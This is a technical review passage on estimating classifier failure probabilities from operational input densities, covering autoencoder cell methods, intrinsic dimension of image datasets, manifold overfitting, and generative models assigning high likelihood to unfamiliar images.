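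Zhao and colleagues estimate the cell weights in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which compresses each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16. They divide this space into cells, fit a kernel density estimate to the compressed images, and rank the cells by weight. But small disturbances to an image have to be tested in pixel space, so they take many sample images from each latent cell, surround each image with a small region of pixel space, and average the network's error rate over those regions.

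They had enough computing time for 170,000 latent cells for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds each, and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds each. They suggest that, in principle, one should continue until the chosen cells hold, say, 99% of the total weight and assume that the network always fails in the rest. This assumption would be cautious, but the remaining 1% alone would prevent anyone from claiming a pmi below 0.01.

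They do not report how much probability their chosen cells held, and it may have been very little. Training pushes an autoencoder's codes towards a standard normal distribution. If the MNIST codes followed that distribution exactly, the 170,000 most probable cells with sides of 0.1 would together hold about a millionth of the probability. The actual codes may cluster more tightly, which would raise that fraction.

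Dong and colleagues replace the ranking with random sampling. They start from the recorded images, encode each one, and give it a weight $w_i$ equal to the estimated density of its code. They then decode the code into a "clean" image and surround that with a region of pixel space, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10. After measuring the error rate in $k$ randomly chosen regions, they compute

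$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},\qquad
\mathrm{Var}(\hat\lambda)=\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\hat\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}-\hat\lambda^2\right).$$

The upper bound follows as before. Errors inside a region may be extremely rare, so their probability is estimated by multilevel splitting, which calculates it as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

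The table also includes networks that Dong and colleagues trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them.

| Network | Test error | Zhao and colleagues: top cells | Dong and colleagues: random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | – | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.085 | 0.234 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.163 | – | 0.097 |

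For MNIST with ordinary training, the two papers report the same training error and the same test error, but the second estimate is 77 times lower than the first. The second estimate also fits poorly with the test result, because a pmi of 0.00047 implies about five errors in the 10,000 test images and the network made 235. The decoded images may be easier to classify because they lack some of the detail and irregularity of real handwriting.

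The weighting itself introduces another error. If the recorded images are random draws from use, common kinds of image already appear in the sample in proportion to their frequency, and weighting them by density counts that frequency twice. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\int \lambda(z)\,p(z)^2\,dz}{\int p(z)^2\,dz}\quad\text{instead of}\quad \int \lambda(z)\,p(z)\,dz ,$$

where $z$ is the latent code. Suppose two latent regions of equal volume hold 90% and 10% of the images, and the network errs on 1% of the first and 20% of the second. The true error rate is 2.9%, but the formula gives 1.2%. With random draws from use, the plain average over the sampled regions would be the right one to take. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues found that this average was above the test error and that the weighted estimate was far below it.

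Uneven weights also make the computed variance too small, because the formula divides by $k-1$ even when a few regions dominate the sum. If 1% of the regions carry 90% of the weight, the sample is equivalent to only about $k/81$ equally weighted regions.

### The robot studies

Dong and colleagues applied the same procedure to an underwater robot that inspects equipment in a simulated wave tank. Its detector recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. Each image has 196,608 numbers, which an autoencoder compresses to eight. The researchers also drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to trace how misclassifying an object could bring the robot too close to it. The tree could be used to calculate the highest acceptable pmi from a safety limit for the robot.

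The estimates stabilized as the number of sampled regions grew, and the weighted and unweighted results were similar because the estimated density was fairly flat. Adversarial training improved both sets of results. The images came from a simulator, so the weights reflect how often simulated missions produce each kind of image, and these frequencies may differ at a real wind farm.

The second robot was a real ground vehicle that detected five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues concluded that such training could harm reliability if it reduced ordinary accuracy too much.

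Dong and colleagues could check the method against direct sampling in a medical example, a decision tree with only 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain Monte Carlo samples. However, the estimated failure rate rose as they enlarged the radius of the region around each record. They found this intuitive, since larger disturbances create more uncertainty, but the pmi is defined by the inputs that occur in use and doesn't depend on a radius. When the regions surround recorded examples and don't fill the whole space, the radius amounts to an assumption about how far real inputs vary.

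### Do the assumptions hold?

**Data sampled from use.** Balanced training data, mentioned earlier, violate this assumption. Dong and colleagues reply that an assessor can build a separate operational dataset by reweighting records, adding simulated data or using experts' knowledge of similar products. This dataset needs no labels, because the density estimate uses only the inputs. That is a real advantage, as a fleet can record millions of frames far more cheaply than people can label them. But if the *labelled* data already come from use, their ordinary error rate is an unbiased estimate of the pmi and the cells are unnecessary. (Dong and colleagues also cite work on conservative bounds for software whose test and operational profiles differ.)

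**One true label per cell.** Yang and colleagues calculated their separation distances for the house-number dataset SVHN after removing three of its 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. They note that they measured datasets, not the underlying distribution, which may contain closer pairs too rare to appear in a test set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) likewise notes that the check looks only for nearby observed examples of another class. Other kinds of data are less well separated. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), 5 of 13 datasets contained nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly where the features were yes-or-no values.

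Dong and colleagues believe that a stable separation exists wherever inputs have a physical meaning, and recommend re-estimating $r$ as data accumulate. The estimate can only shrink, which requires smaller cells, and for MNIST, halving the sides of the cells multiplies their number by about $10^{236}$. Fog is a more basic difficulty because it reduces the difference between images with and without a pedestrian. In the earlier example of a person in a dark coat 50 metres away in fog, the coat and the wall behind differ in brightness by 0.09. Removing the person changes no pixel by more than that, so $r$ can be at most 0.045 for a pedestrian classifier. At 100 metres $r$ can be at most 0.01, and this limit falls towards zero as the fog thickens.

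Both papers treat every point in a cell as equally likely, reasoning that inputs this similar differ only by noise. They acknowledge that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution, and that a safety case would have to justify the choice of distribution.

In images, this choice has a large effect on the result. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 shifts each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image independently, typically by 15 levels out of 255, which is far more than a good camera adds in daylight. Siedel and colleagues found that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 91.7% of clean images but only 59.3% of images with uniform noise of up to 0.106, half the separation distance. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 did worse on clean images (88.6%) but far better on the noisy ones (88.3%).

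Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same reversal. Adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi from 0.315 to 0.097, while the test error rose from 0.085 to 0.163. If images in use resemble the test images, an operator who chose the network with the lower estimated pmi would get nearly twice as many errors.

The variance formula omits covariances because it assumes that the estimates are independent. Zhao and colleagues make this assumption mainly to simplify the mathematics, and suggest that Bayesian methods with joint priors could relax it. But the weights all come from one density estimate, and in the Siemens example its bandwidth was 50 times the width of a cell. A chance cluster of data points therefore raises thousands of weights together. Suppose every cell contributes equally and each weight has a standard error of 10%. If the errors were independent, the total over 62,500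 cells would have a standard error of 0.04%. If they moved together within blocks of 50 by 50 cells, there would be only 25 independent blocks, and the standard error would be 2%.

Weights estimated from a density over an autoencoder's latent codes do not carry over directly to images, because the decoder stretches some parts of the latent space more than others and many different images can share almost the same code. The codes may also omit information that affects the classifier's output. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) grouped autoencoder codes into clusters and compared the clusters with the true classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, MNIST scored 0.565, CIFAR-10 0.105 and SVHN 0.015. Images sampled from their density estimate did resemble the training images much more closely than images decoded from uniformly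 random codes, but random codes are a weak baseline. The weights are also doubtful because density estimation needs a lot of data and the densities that deep networks learn have faults.

Both papers list problems they leave unsolved. An assessor still has to learn the operational density from sparse data in many dimensions, find the correct labels for unlabelled regions, and work out how real inputs vary within a small region. Measuring very rare errors efficiently and sampling small regions without bias are also hard. Dong and colleagues expect self-driving cars to be an easier case because millions of miles of road tests have been recorded.

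Siedel and colleagues add that the method does not scale well to many dimensions and that its result has no distinct interpretation. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method is as rigorous with weaker assumptions, but random sampling from use requires far fewer assumptions. As explained earlier, the sample size it requires does not depend on the number of pixels, although Dong and colleagues object that the sample must be very large because there are so many possible images.

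### Operational adversarial examples

The weights are more useful for deciding where to look for faults. An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies because of a small change. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, define an *operational* adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. They consider natural disturbances but not deliberate attacks, because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software to show why frequency matters. About a third of the faults in that study would each take some 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, so fixing them would hardly improve the reliability that users experience.

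In the proposed method, the developer estimates the operational profile, picks starting images that are both common and likely to cause errors, and searches near each one for realistic images that the network gets wrong. The developer then retrains the network on these, assesses its reliability, and repeats the search until the reliability is high enough.

Huang and colleagues put the first stages into practice with a density estimate on autoencoder codes. Their encoder represents each image $i$ as a small Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and they use that standard deviation as the bandwidth for the image:

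$$\hat p(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_{\sigma_i}(z-\mu_i).$$

The method multiplies this density by an indicator of how fragile the network's answer is, and chooses the images with the highest products. A genetic algorithm then alters each chosen image within its separation distance, looking for changes that people would hardly notice but that cause the network to make an error.

Mistakes in the density are tolerable in this use, because a wrong weight wastes some tests but doesn't bias a published failure rate. The number of errors the search finds can't be used to estimate the pmi, because the search targets areas where errors are likely.

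### Fewer cells, with names

Recent work on language models uses the same weighted sum with far fewer cells. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the requests to a system of cooperating models into a few classes by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the available evidence. It estimates the weight of each class from a usage log, with an interval that narrows as the log grows, and includes this uncertainty in the final reliability claim.

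Two classes are enough for the weights to matter, as with the dogs and cats. Zhao cites results from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the inferred reliability. The mixes were illustrative rather than measured in use.

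Salako and Muhammad assess a vehicle's classifier without dividing the input space into cells. They treat its rates of false alarms and missed detections as unknown and update a prior belief about them with results from operation. To be cautious, they search a set of plausible priors for the one that least supports the reliability claim. Their calculation still requires a stable pattern of use.

For a camera network, an assessor could likewise put an interval on the weight of each of a few dozen named conditions, but would still need representative images from each. With $10^{472}$ cells, nearly all the weights come from the smoothing in the density estimate rather than from counts.

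## Do images have few enough dimensions for density estimation?

A density estimate fills the gaps between recorded images by smoothing, and the gaps widen as the number of dimensions grows. A classical result gives the cost. If the true density has smoothness $s$, roughly the number of derivatives it has, then the squared error of an estimate from $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions falls at best in proportion to

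$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) credits this rate to Stone's 1980 and 1982 papers. Kernel density estimation reaches it with a suitable kernel and bandwidth, so no other general-purpose method can converge faster. For $s=2$ the exponent is $-4/(4+d)$, so halving the error takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the squared error |
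|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times as much |
| 13 | 19 times |
| 40 | about 2,000 times |
| 152 | about 550 billion times |
| 3,072 (a 32-by-32 colour image) | about $10^{231}$ times |
| 6.2 million (a 1920-by-1080 colour frame) | about $10^{468{,}000}$ times |

Driving scenarios with four parameters belong in the first row. If $d$ is the number of values in an image, nobody can estimate the density this way.

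A smoother density would be easier to estimate. With $s=20$, the error in forty dimensions falls as fast with sample size as it does in four dimensions with $s=2$, but nobody can check that the density of street scenes has twenty derivatives. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) adds that exploiting smoothness above 2 requires kernels with negative parts, so the estimated density can be negative in places.

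The rate also applies to the hardest density of a given smoothness, and the density of real images may be easier to estimate. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality* takes the practical success of generative models as a hint that it is. It also cites a result for variables whose dependencies form a tree, where the error at a point falls as $n^{-1/4}$ in any number of dimensions. The dependencies between pixels don't form a tree, since each pixel depends on neighbours on every side, so a similar result for images would have to rely on some other simplifying structure.

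### The manifold hypothesis

If a fixed camera photographs a ball on a table under constant light, the ball's two coordinates determine every pixel. The possible frames therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 6.2 million dimensions. A manifold generalizes such a surface to any number of dimensions, and looks flat at close range. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. The number of dimensions of this manifold is called the intrinsic dimension.

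The usual starting point for measurements is *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). It repeats two arguments for the hypothesis that images have few intrinsic dimensions: small changes in contrast or brightness turn any image into other plausible images, and pixels chosen at random almost never produce a meaningful picture. The second argument shows that images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, but that part could still have many dimensions. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, say that researchers still debate it.

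According to the theory summarised in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022), the amount of data needed for density estimation grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension if the images lie on a manifold, and with the number of pixels if they don't.

### Counting dimensions from neighbours

Most estimates of the number of dimensions use distances between images. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside if the data lie on a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, therefore, most neighbours within a given radius are almost that far away, and the distances to the nearest few are almost equal.

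The maximum likelihood method turns this into a number. For each image $x$, the analyst finds the distances $T_1(x),\dots,T_k(x)$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the dataset. Assuming that the density is constant across that neighbourhood, the estimated dimension at $x$ is

$$\hat m(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\ln T_k(x)-\ln T_j(x)\big)}.$$

The estimated dimension is about 6 if a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 8, 9 and 10, and about 33 if they are at 9.6, 9.8 and 10. To get one estimate for the whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the inverses of the points' estimates and invert the result.

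A variant called TwoNN uses only each image's two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, half of all images should have a second neighbour more than $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the first. That factor is 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.017 for forty, so small distortions in the distances can change the estimated dimension considerably.

### Pope and colleagues' measurements

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum likelihood method to seven public datasets, including these five:

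| Dataset | Content | Estimate, $k=3$ | Estimate, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, ten classes | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, many classes | 26 | 43 |

An ImageNet image at the usual size consists of 150,528 numbers, so an intrinsic dimension of 43 would be a huge reduction. But halving the squared error of a density estimate in 43 dimensions would still take about 3,400 times as much data.

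To check the method, they used BigGAN, a network that generates an image from 128 input numbers. They held most of the inputs at zero and let the rest vary, which gave images whose dimension could not exceed the number of free inputs. For 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs and $k=20$, the estimates were as follows:

| Free inputs | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 5.5 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

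The method's estimates are tolerable up to about 32 dimensions and then level off. That might be because the extra inputs barely alter the picture, but another test suggests that the method is the cause. Adding random noise with at least 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10 produced an estimate of only 197 at $k=5$. The paper attributes the shortfall to too few samples.

The estimated dimension of CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the estimator. Maximum likelihood gave 21 at $k=5$, while three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96. Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because the others did badly on generated images with ten free inputs.

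The evidence linking dimension to learning is firmer. Classifiers trained to tell generated basenjis from beagles needed more training images to reach the same test error as the number of free inputs to the image generator rose from 16 to 128. Resizing the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. However, classification is much easier than density estimation, because a network can learn where the boundary between two breeds lies without learning how often each kind of picture occurs.

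### Counting dimensions with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density of images with noise added. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that when the noise is very small, the score points toward the manifold at right angles to it. Subtracting the number of independent directions in which scores point from the number of dimensions of the image space therefore gives the number of dimensions of the manifold.

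To apply this to an image of $D$ numbers, they make $4D$ copies with slight noise, compute the score of each, and put the scores side by side as the columns of a matrix $S$. The estimate is

$$\hat d = D-\operatorname{rank} S .$$

In practice the scores point at least slightly in every direction. The method therefore computes the singular values of $S$, which measure how strongly the scores point in each direction, sorts them from largest to smallest, and counts the values after the largest drop. If an image has 1,000 numbers and the drop comes after the 850th singular value, the intrinsic dimension is 150. The method repeats this for many images and keeps the highest result.

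On artificial pictures of squares with exactly 100 dimensions, this method gave 100 and maximum likelihood gave 34 to 38. On MNIST, it gave 152 and maximum likelihood gave 13 or 14. By the formula for $s=2$, halving the error takes 19 times as much data if there are 13 dimensions and 550 billion times as much if there are 152.

Stanczuk and colleagues support the higher figure with autoencoders. Reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 latent dimensions and largely levelled off at about 152. This is suggestive, but an autoencoder can need more latent dimensions than the manifold has. A continuous code needs two numbers to describe a circle, for example, though a circle is one-dimensional. The true value for MNIST may lie somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues' cell method compressed MNIST digits into 8 numbers, fewer than nearly all the published estimates of their dimension,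 so images within one latent cell may still vary in many ways.

*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster method, FLIPD, which measures how quickly the density at an image rises as the noise shrinks. Halving the noise multiplies the density by about $2^{D-d}$, so a point on a curve ($d = 1$) in three-dimensional space ($D = 3$) gains a factor of 4. FLIPD needs one trained diffusion model and is fast enough for Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. Leung (2025) proved the formula correct under realistic assumptions in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*. On natural images, however, the estimates change with the type of network, and Kamkari and colleagues recommend them as a measure of *relative* complexity. The estimates also come out too low when a model has begun to memorise its training images, because such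 models lose directions of variation (*Losing dimensions*, 2024).

### Can the estimates at least rank datasets?

Researchers often treat neighbour-based estimates as lower bounds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats its TwoNN estimates this way, though it says its samples are large enough to measure natural image concepts reliably. If the estimates were consistently too low, comparisons between datasets would still be valid. Pope and colleagues found some evidence that such comparisons work at low dimensions. They applied four kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling, to images of letters, adding one kind at a time, and the estimate rose each time, from 3.2 to 9.4.

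Schulte and Rügamer show that estimates of intrinsic dimension can be unreliable even for comparisons. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, cannot increase the intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer in a neural network is such a map, yet estimates for successive layers of real networks typically rise before they fall. The true dimension can't have risen, so the estimates don't track even its relative changes. The proof concerns layers inside networks, but analysts use the same estimators on raw images. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the underestimation grows drastically with the true dimension. The benchmarks in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) go no higher than 70 intrinsic dimensions in a space of 96, so they are weak evidence of how the estimators perform on camera frames.

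### Noise gives every pixel a dimension

A real camera adds a little independent noise to each pixel, so its images strictly vary in as many directions as there are pixels, and their intrinsic dimension depends on the scale of measurement. With few images, neighbouring images are far apart compared with the noise, so the estimated dimension reflects only broad changes in the scene. As more images are added, neighbours get closer together and the noise starts to raise the estimate.

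*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced TwoNN, recommends estimating the dimension on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. In artificial data with two main directions, which the paper calls "soft", and slight noise, the estimate stayed at 2 for samples of around 1,000 points. For MNIST's handwritten twos, the plateau lay between 300 and 500 images.

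This definition is sensible, but it makes the number of dimensions depend on the chosen scale. A finite sample also can't distinguish a true surface from an extremely thin slab. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) notes that estimating the dimension is ill-posed without restrictions on the possible distributions, because the worst-case error does not shrink to zero even as the sample grows. The right scale for a reliability claim is the smallest change that affects the network's answer. If sensor noise can change that answer, as it may in the dark, an assessor can't ignore the noise directions.

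### Several manifolds at once

Fewer things can vary in an image of an empty motorway than in one of a crowded junction. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. They tested whether the manifolds are separate using generators that transform noise continuously, so a single generator can't produce disconnected sets of images. With the same computing budget, one generator per class produced better samples than a single generator on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On SVHN the difference was within the margin of error, and on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, separate generators did worse.

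Their dimension estimates also varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. In Stanczuk and colleagues' study, the estimates for digits ranged from 66 for ones to 152 for nines. In CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates were somewhat harder to classify, with a correlation of about −0.25 between dimension and accuracy.

A single dimension estimate for a mixture of images can be badly misleading. Brown and colleagues combined 64,000 generated pictures of golden retrievers, with an estimated dimension of 22, with 64,000 simpler ones estimated at 3. The estimate for the combined set was 5. The formula averages inverses, which gives the simpler images most of the influence, whereas the mathematical dimension of a union is that of its highest-dimensional member. Suppose 90% of a fleet's frames show motorways and have 10 dimensions, while the other 10% show city streets, where most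 of the pedestrians are, and have 60. Even if each part were measured perfectly, the formula would give about 11 for the whole.

### Driving images, lidar and medical scans

Rahane and Subramanian (2020), in *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets*, used maximum likelihood to estimate the intrinsic dimension of four collections of road images. The estimates were 11.4 for Cityscapes, 11.9 for the India Driving Dataset, 13.7 for BDD and 30.1 for Mapillary Vistas, which also includes pictures from mobile phones. They warn that the Mapillary estimate had a high variance. The other three are below Pope and colleagues' estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10's tiny photographs at $k=20$. These values seem too low to be the number of ways a street can vary, even though road scenes from a fixed camera resemble one another.

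Chawda, Vierling and Berns (2022), in *Dimensionality of data sets in object detection networks*, used TwoNN on 400 images from KITTI, another driving dataset, and estimated about 84 dimensions for the output of an object detector's first pooling layer. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, the images must have at least as many dimensions as that output, so if 84 is right, KITTI has about seven times Cityscapes' figure. The estimate looks doubtful, however, because it rose to about 187 when they shifted each image up or down by a random amount. One number describes a vertical shift, so the shifts should add at most one dimension.

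The way images are recorded can also distort dimension estimates. In continuous video, a frame's nearest neighbours are often the frames just before and after it, which lie along a single curve. The estimated dimension of raw fleet video could therefore be close to 1, however varied the roads are.

*Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) studies the local dimension of the points within a single lidar cloud. For example, the points on a bridge's cables should have dimension one and those on its deck dimension two. Local dimension helps to classify objects in a scan, but it does not measure how many ways whole scans vary, which is needed to estimate the operational input distribution.

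*The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Konz, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used maximum likelihood to estimate the intrinsic dimension of seven medical image collections. The estimates were 13 for knee X-rays, 14 for X-rays of bones and joints, and 20 for chest X-rays, all well below ImageNet's 43. Each sample had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a balance that few clinics would see. Despite their lower dimensions, all three tasks were harder to learn than ImageNet classification from the same number of training images.

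Konz and Mazurowski (2024) offer an explanation in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. A small tumour changes the label of a scan but hardly changes the picture. They measured how similar two images can be and still have different labels, and found that labels change about 2.5 times as sharply with distance between images for medical images as for natural ones. They also use the fact that the distance from a new image to its nearest training image shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ training images in $d$ dimensions. In 20 dimensions, doubling the dataset shortens that distance by only 3.4%.

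### When nobody knows the manifold

An analyst can benefit from the manifold without mapping it. A straight line between two nearby images is nearly as long as the path along the manifold, so a kernel estimate can use ordinary distances. The estimate still needs the right dimension $d$ in its divisor, $nh^d$. With a bandwidth of $h=0.1$, using $d=13$ instead of $d=152$ would change every density value by a factor of $10^{139}$. On a single manifold, that factor is the same everywhere and disappears when the total is scaled to 1. On a union of manifolds, the factors differ, so the estimate can misstate how common city frames are compared with motorway frames.

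If all images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space, the probability per unit of pixel volume is infinite on the surface and zero off it. A model trained to maximise likelihood can then keep raising the likelihood by concentrating its probability ever closer to the surface. Brown and colleagues call the result manifold overfitting, and it can prevent a model from learning the distribution even with infinite data.

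The effect could be strong for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image and an intrinsic dimension of 26. Halving the thickness of the model's layer around the surface raises the log-likelihood of every image by about 2,100. If the model makes one kind of image a thousand times too rare, the log-likelihood of those images falls by only 7. Training can therefore raise the likelihood far more by thinning the layer than by getting the frequencies right, although sensor noise limits how thin the layer can usefully become. As one remedy, Brown and colleagues compress the images first and then fit a density to the codes.

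Diffusion models avoid the infinite values by working with noisy images, whose density is finite. Kamkari and colleagues say that these models can learn distributions on low-dimensional manifolds, whereas normalizing flows struggle to. Without such structure, the score is no easier to learn than the density. *Optimal score estimation* reports that the error in the estimated score falls at best as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in 40 dimensions takes about four million times as much data.

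Whether diffusion models need an amount of data that depends only on the intrinsic dimension is one of the two questions behind *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026). It observes that earlier theory mostly leaves out the manifold's curvature and edges, and that the models often struggle with fine local detail even when the overall picture is coherent. A distant pedestrian in a camera frame is a fine local detail. (Local dimension also helps to explain why likelihoods can mislead, as Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue.)

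### The rare images

Suppose an assessor accepts an intrinsic dimension of 20 and has a million independent frames, spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube. Estimating the density at some point to within about 10% takes roughly 100 frames near that point. The table shows the size of a smaller cube that would contain 100 of the million frames.

| Intrinsic dimension | Side of the smaller cube, as a share of the whole |
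|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 152 | 94% |

In 20 dimensions, the "nearby" frames span most of the range in every direction. Where frames are a thousand times rarer than average, the neighbourhood would have to span 89% of the range in each direction. A neighbourhood that wide includes many common frames, so the density estimate mostly reflects those. If a detector fails mainly on the rare frames, almost all of the error in their density passes into the estimated pmi.

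A low intrinsic dimension helps explain why networks can learn from images, but the published estimates are too uncertain, and mostly too high, to justify calculating a failure probability from an estimated density. They may still help assessors plan tests, for instance by suggesting which classes need more examples. An assessor who can label enough frames sampled randomly from use can estimate the failure probability from those frames, without modelling the image manifold.

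Importance sampling also requires the operational and test distributions to lie on the same manifold; otherwise its weights are meaningless. If simulated fog images lie on a slightly different surface from real ones, the operational density is zero at almost every simulated image. Every failure found in the simulator would then get a weight of zero, however often its real counterpart occurs on the road.

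## Why do generative models give some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood?

In 2018, two groups found that, for some pairs of image collections, a generative model trained on one collection gives higher likelihoods to images from the other. This is a problem for a safeguard that several researchers had proposed for classifiers, which is to fit a density to the training images and refuse to classify any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. The safeguard is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source other than the one that produced the training data. It assumes that such inputs get low likelihoods, as an image that could never come from a street should get from a model of street scenes.

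### House numbers and animals

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN's house numbers, which the model had never seen. They reported the results in bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

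where $D$ is the number of values in an image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. They did the same with FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST's handwritten digits.

| Flow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
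| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 encodes images of house numbers (SVHN) in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the flow's density at a typical house number is about $10^{994}$ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few odd images don't explain the difference.

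A flow trained on ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10, than to ImageNet itself. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found it independently for Glow. The effect does not occur in reverse. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, as one would expect.

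The flow's log density of the noise was slightly lower for house numbers (SVHN) than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term, which accounts for stretching, was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, so chance variation between training runs is not the cause. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

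### Contrast and smoothness

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on contrast. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image, which is nearly the same for both collections. With $q$ for the unfamiliar images and $p^*$ for the training images, the difference in average log-likelihood is then roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*}\big)\Big\},$$

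where $x_0$ is the average image, $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two collections, and $\nabla^2\log p$ measures how the log density curves. For the constant-volume flow the curvature is negative, so images that vary less around the average get higher likelihoods. SVHN's pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels. The formula also gives the right order for the flow trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of these collections. As a further check, pulling the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

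However, the difference in the variance of individual pixels is too small to explain the whole gap. Based on the published variances, a Gaussian with independent pixels, fitted to CIFAR-10, would give SVHN an advantage of only about 400 bits. Even a Gaussian that included the correlations between pixels could not give any image more than about 2,200 bits over the average training image. Glow's gap is 3,300 bits, so Glow must be adjusting its density to each image in some way that a single Gaussian cannot.

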